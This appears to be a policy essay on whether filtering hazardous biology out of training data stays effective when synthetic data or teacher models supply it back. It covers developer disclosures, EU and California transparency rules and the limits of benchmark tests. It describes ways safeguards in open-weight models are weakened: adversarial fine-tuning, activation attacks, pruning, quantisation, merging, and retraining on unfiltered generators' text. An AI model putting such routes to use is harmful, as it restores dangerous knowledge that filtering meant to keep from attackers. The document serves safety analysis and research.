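The developer that reused its web classifier is in a better position, but it doesn't know whether the classifier caught 95% of the passages about gallium or 50%. It could estimate this by labelling a sample of the textbooks. High recall would also largely address the concern about the generator, because little of the generator's knowledge about gallium could have reached the student.

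Measuring recall wouldn't help the developer that used an unfiltered teacher's probabilities, because the probabilities might convey the melting point even if no document contains it. The developer would need a teacher without the knowledge, or good evidence that facts don't pass to students this way. Experiments so far haven't settled whether they do.

All three models might still lack the fact. But if the only evidence for this is a test of the finished model, the developer should cite the test, not the filter.

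### What developers disclose

None of the developers that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave precise details of their safety filters, and this still seems largely true. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers' model cards often leave out the amount of data filtered and the computing used to filter it. That makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in some models and not in others.

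OpenAI has published more than most developers about its open-weight GPT-OSS models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous an attacker could make these models, adds that the company roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

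Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject from it. If OpenAI dropped half of the documents at random, a fact stated in ten of them would disappear completely only about one time in a thousand (½ multiplied by itself ten times). Removing a subject would therefore depend almost entirely on the filter, and OpenAI hasn't published the filter's recall. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's study found the filtering ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on implementation details, which developers tend to leave out.

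OpenAI says less about the later stages. It describes the post-training data as problems from coding, maths, science and other fields, without mentioning a hazard filter or saying which models wrote any of the text. The same card's abstract (Agarwal et al., 2025) mentions "large-scale distillation" but doesn't name the teacher model. The teacher could have been another OpenAI model with similarly filtered data, since GPT-4o's data went through the same filters, but outsiders can't tell. This uncertainty extends to other companies' models. GPT-OSS wrote science traces for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, so that model's lineage also includes an unnamed teacher.

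In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google says that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data for Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models, and that it may also have used fine-tuned internal models. It refers to "safety filtering" and gives pornographic, violent and illegal sexual content as examples. It doesn't mention biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, or say which stages the filter covered.

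Reflection AI reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it combined several of its own teacher models through on-policy distillation to develop its open-weight model Beam. In this method, the student usually writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to each token. The teachers may well know the hazardous subjects, since the company left filters for individual harms to future work, and it doesn't claim that they lack this knowledge. It rates Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models.

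| Model | What the developer says it filtered for safety | Stage | Generators or teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | Pretraining | Distillation, teacher unnamed |
| Gemma 4 | Pornographic, violent and illegal sexual content, as examples | Not specified | Gemini 3 family, possibly internal models |
| Beam | Sexual content and personal data | Pretraining | The developer's own teacher models |
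| Nemotron 3 Nano | Political content, among other things | Post-training | Qwen3, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and others |
| Anthropic's experimental models | Information about weapons of mass destruction | Pretraining | Not specified |

OpenAI describes a filter for hazardous biology but doesn't name its teacher models. NVIDIA identifies its generators in detail but doesn't describe such a filter for the traces they generated. An outsider would need details of both the filter and the generators for the same model to check a safety claim.

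Anthropic's entry describes an experiment, not a released model. Chen and colleagues describe their classifiers and report the effect on WMDP scores, which is more than companies usually say about released models, but they don't say how much text they removed. OpenAI has become vaguer about its current models. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, it says only that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks. It lists its sources as public information, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, and doesn't separately mention text written by models.

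Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed hazard filter is also a guide to hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the filtered pretraining data as a precaution. However, a developer could publish the share of documents removed, the recall on each kind of data and the names of its generators without revealing any blocked terms.

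### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

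The template's section on synthetic data requires a provider to state whether it created such data or had someone create it, whether the data is text, images, audio or video, and which models generated it. The provider doesn't have to state how much of the data there is, what subjects it covers, at what stage of training it was used, or what the generators were trained on. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the template doesn't require specific details of the data.

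The wording also leaves out synthetic data that a company downloads. A company that trains on one of NVIDIA's public synthetic collections hasn't created or commissioned that data, so it would presumably list the collection among its public datasets, where the template has no field for the generator.

The template also has no required field for hazard filtering. It covers the removal of illegal content, but most of what a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* removes is legal, including virology papers. A developer could describe such a filter under "other information", which is optional. The omission fits the purpose of the duty, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes as increasing transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

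In *Gemma 4* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin scored Google's summary for Gemma 4. It gave the part on synthetic and other data 100% for completeness, although Google names only a model family and some unspecified internal models. A developer can evidently complete this part of the form without giving the information that a safety claim would need.

Compliance started very low but has improved. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for the latest models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* later counted eleven models from seven providers, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Anthropic and xAI have since appeared in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index that grades the summaries. It mostly gives models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a C or C+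 for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers the models and methods that a signatory used to generate synthetic data. The signatory gives this information to the authorities on request and doesn't have to publish it. The code also lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure, but it doesn't require a filter to catch any particular share of the hazardous material.

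California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of their training data and state whether they used synthetic data generation. They may explain why they needed synthetic data, but they don't have to name the generator. They must also say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why, so a developer that filters out hazardous biology would have to mention the filtering at least in general terms. Neither the California law nor the EU template requires developers to test their generators for hazardous knowledge.

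### Is it enough to test the finished model?

Perhaps the history of the training data doesn't matter if the developer tests the model itself. A good test detects knowledge whether it came from a web page that the filter missed, a synthetic textbook or a teacher model's output probabilities. Even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't show what the model had learned from it. Records also have gaps, and anyone with access to the finished model can test it without them.

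OpenAI took this approach with GPT-OSS. It fine-tuned the larger model adversarially, as a skilled attacker might, to see whether it could reach the "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned model's performance without that training. If these tests were sound, OpenAI's conclusion does not depend on whether the filter worked or on knowing which model was the teacher.

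This argument is strong when the decision is whether to release one particular model. But Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Most developers therefore don't have the evidence that would make data history unnecessary. And OpenAI was testing for a dangerous level of capability. A model can fall short of that level and still know a good deal about the subject, so it is harder to show that the model lacks the knowledge.

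One difficulty is the size of the tests. The cloze version of WMDP-Bio has 1,076 questions, and a model that guesses will usually score within about 2.6 points of 25%. Each answer that a model actually knows adds only three-quarters of a correct answer on average, because it would have guessed a quarter of them anyway. A model would therefore need to know about 37 of the answers before its score clearly stood out from guessing:

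(37 + 0.25 × 1,039) / 1,076 ≈ 27.6%

One of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored 26.77%, which is consistent with pure guessing but also with knowing about 25 of the answers. If a synthetic textbook had returned a few dozen facts on one narrow topic, the overall score could easily look the same. A developer who knows which topics its generators wrote about can add questions on them.

The questions are also only a proxy, as O'Brien and colleagues stress. WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge and doesn't directly measure whether a model could help with a biological threat, which may also require using tools or interpreting images. Relying on data history also involves a proxy, because the developer needs one to decide what to filter. But the two proxies may have different gaps, since a broad filter can remove practical details that no multiple-choice question covers.

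Testers may also fail to draw out knowledge that the model has. O'Brien and colleagues tried attacks that alter a model's internal activations while it answers. The attacks were surprisingly effective at raising their filtered models' scores on multiple choice but not on the cloze test, perhaps because they made the models better at general test-taking tricks. A tester who had used only one format would have reached a different conclusion.

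Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including deleting some of its weights, storing them at lower precision and merging the model with another. Researchers haven't yet tested these systematically against defences designed to resist tampering. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other groups have attacked them, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps.

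Knowing the data history changes how much reassurance a clean test provides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test detects returned knowledge 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A developer that knows nothing about its generators might put the chance of returned knowledge at 50% before testing, and a clean result would reduce this to 17%. If good documentation of the generators had already reduced the estimate to 5%, the same result would bring it down to about 1%. A developer would therefore want both the documentation and the test.

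OpenAI itself relies on data history when deciding what not to test. It later fine-tuned GPT-OSS to classify content according to a written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says that OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data, and concludes that its earlier worst-case estimates also apply to the new models. This is reasonable, since repeating an expensive study after every small change would be wasteful. But the conclusion depends on knowing what was in the added data, including any reasoning traces or other text that models wrote.

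### Scarce data as protection after release

Testing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their safeguards are also easier to remove, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune away the refusals. Teaching a model the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data is harder than removing its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as a state-of-the-art way to make models resistant to such changes, but adds that researchers don't yet understand which capabilities it works for.

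O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much, since someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. Their argument for lasting protection therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain suitable text. But Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting such text is.

Unfiltered generators weaken a safety claim based on filtering because they can produce large amounts of text with little effort. Some of the work of building a dataset is finding, writing and organising material, and a model can do much of that. Refusals and monitoring may stop people from using a generator this way when a company controls access to it, but they offer much less protection when the generator's weights are public.

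However, a generator can't supply knowledge it doesn't have. Its text will also contain mistakes, which a non-expert may be unable to find. Even the real papers in *Deep Ignorance* seem to have restored only part of the lost proxy knowledge, so a generator's less detailed account might restore less. Scarcity should therefore protect specialised knowledge better than standard textbook material.

Someone with an unfiltered generator could ask it for the hazardous information directly. They would have reason to retrain a filtered model on the generator's text only if that model were better at something else, such as planning or using tools. The most worrying combination is therefore a highly capable filtered model and an older, weaker generator that still knows the subject. Training on the generator's text could give the more capable model the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep from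 it.

This protection may also weaken over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. A filtered model keeps the same weights after release, while the generators available to an attacker improve. A developer that relies on scarcity should therefore say which generators it has considered and how long it expects the protection to last.

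Nobody seems to have measured how much easier unfiltered generators make it to retrain a filtered model. Researchers could test this with a harmless subject, such as the ordinary medicine that Rathi and Radford filtered out. They could fine-tune copies of a filtered model on real medical articles and on text from several generators with different levels of medical knowledge, then compare how much of each is needed to restore the same cloze score. If generated text worked nearly as well as the articles, the scarcity of human-written text would offer little protection, and each new unfiltered open-weight model could weaken the safeguards of filtered models that other companies had already released.
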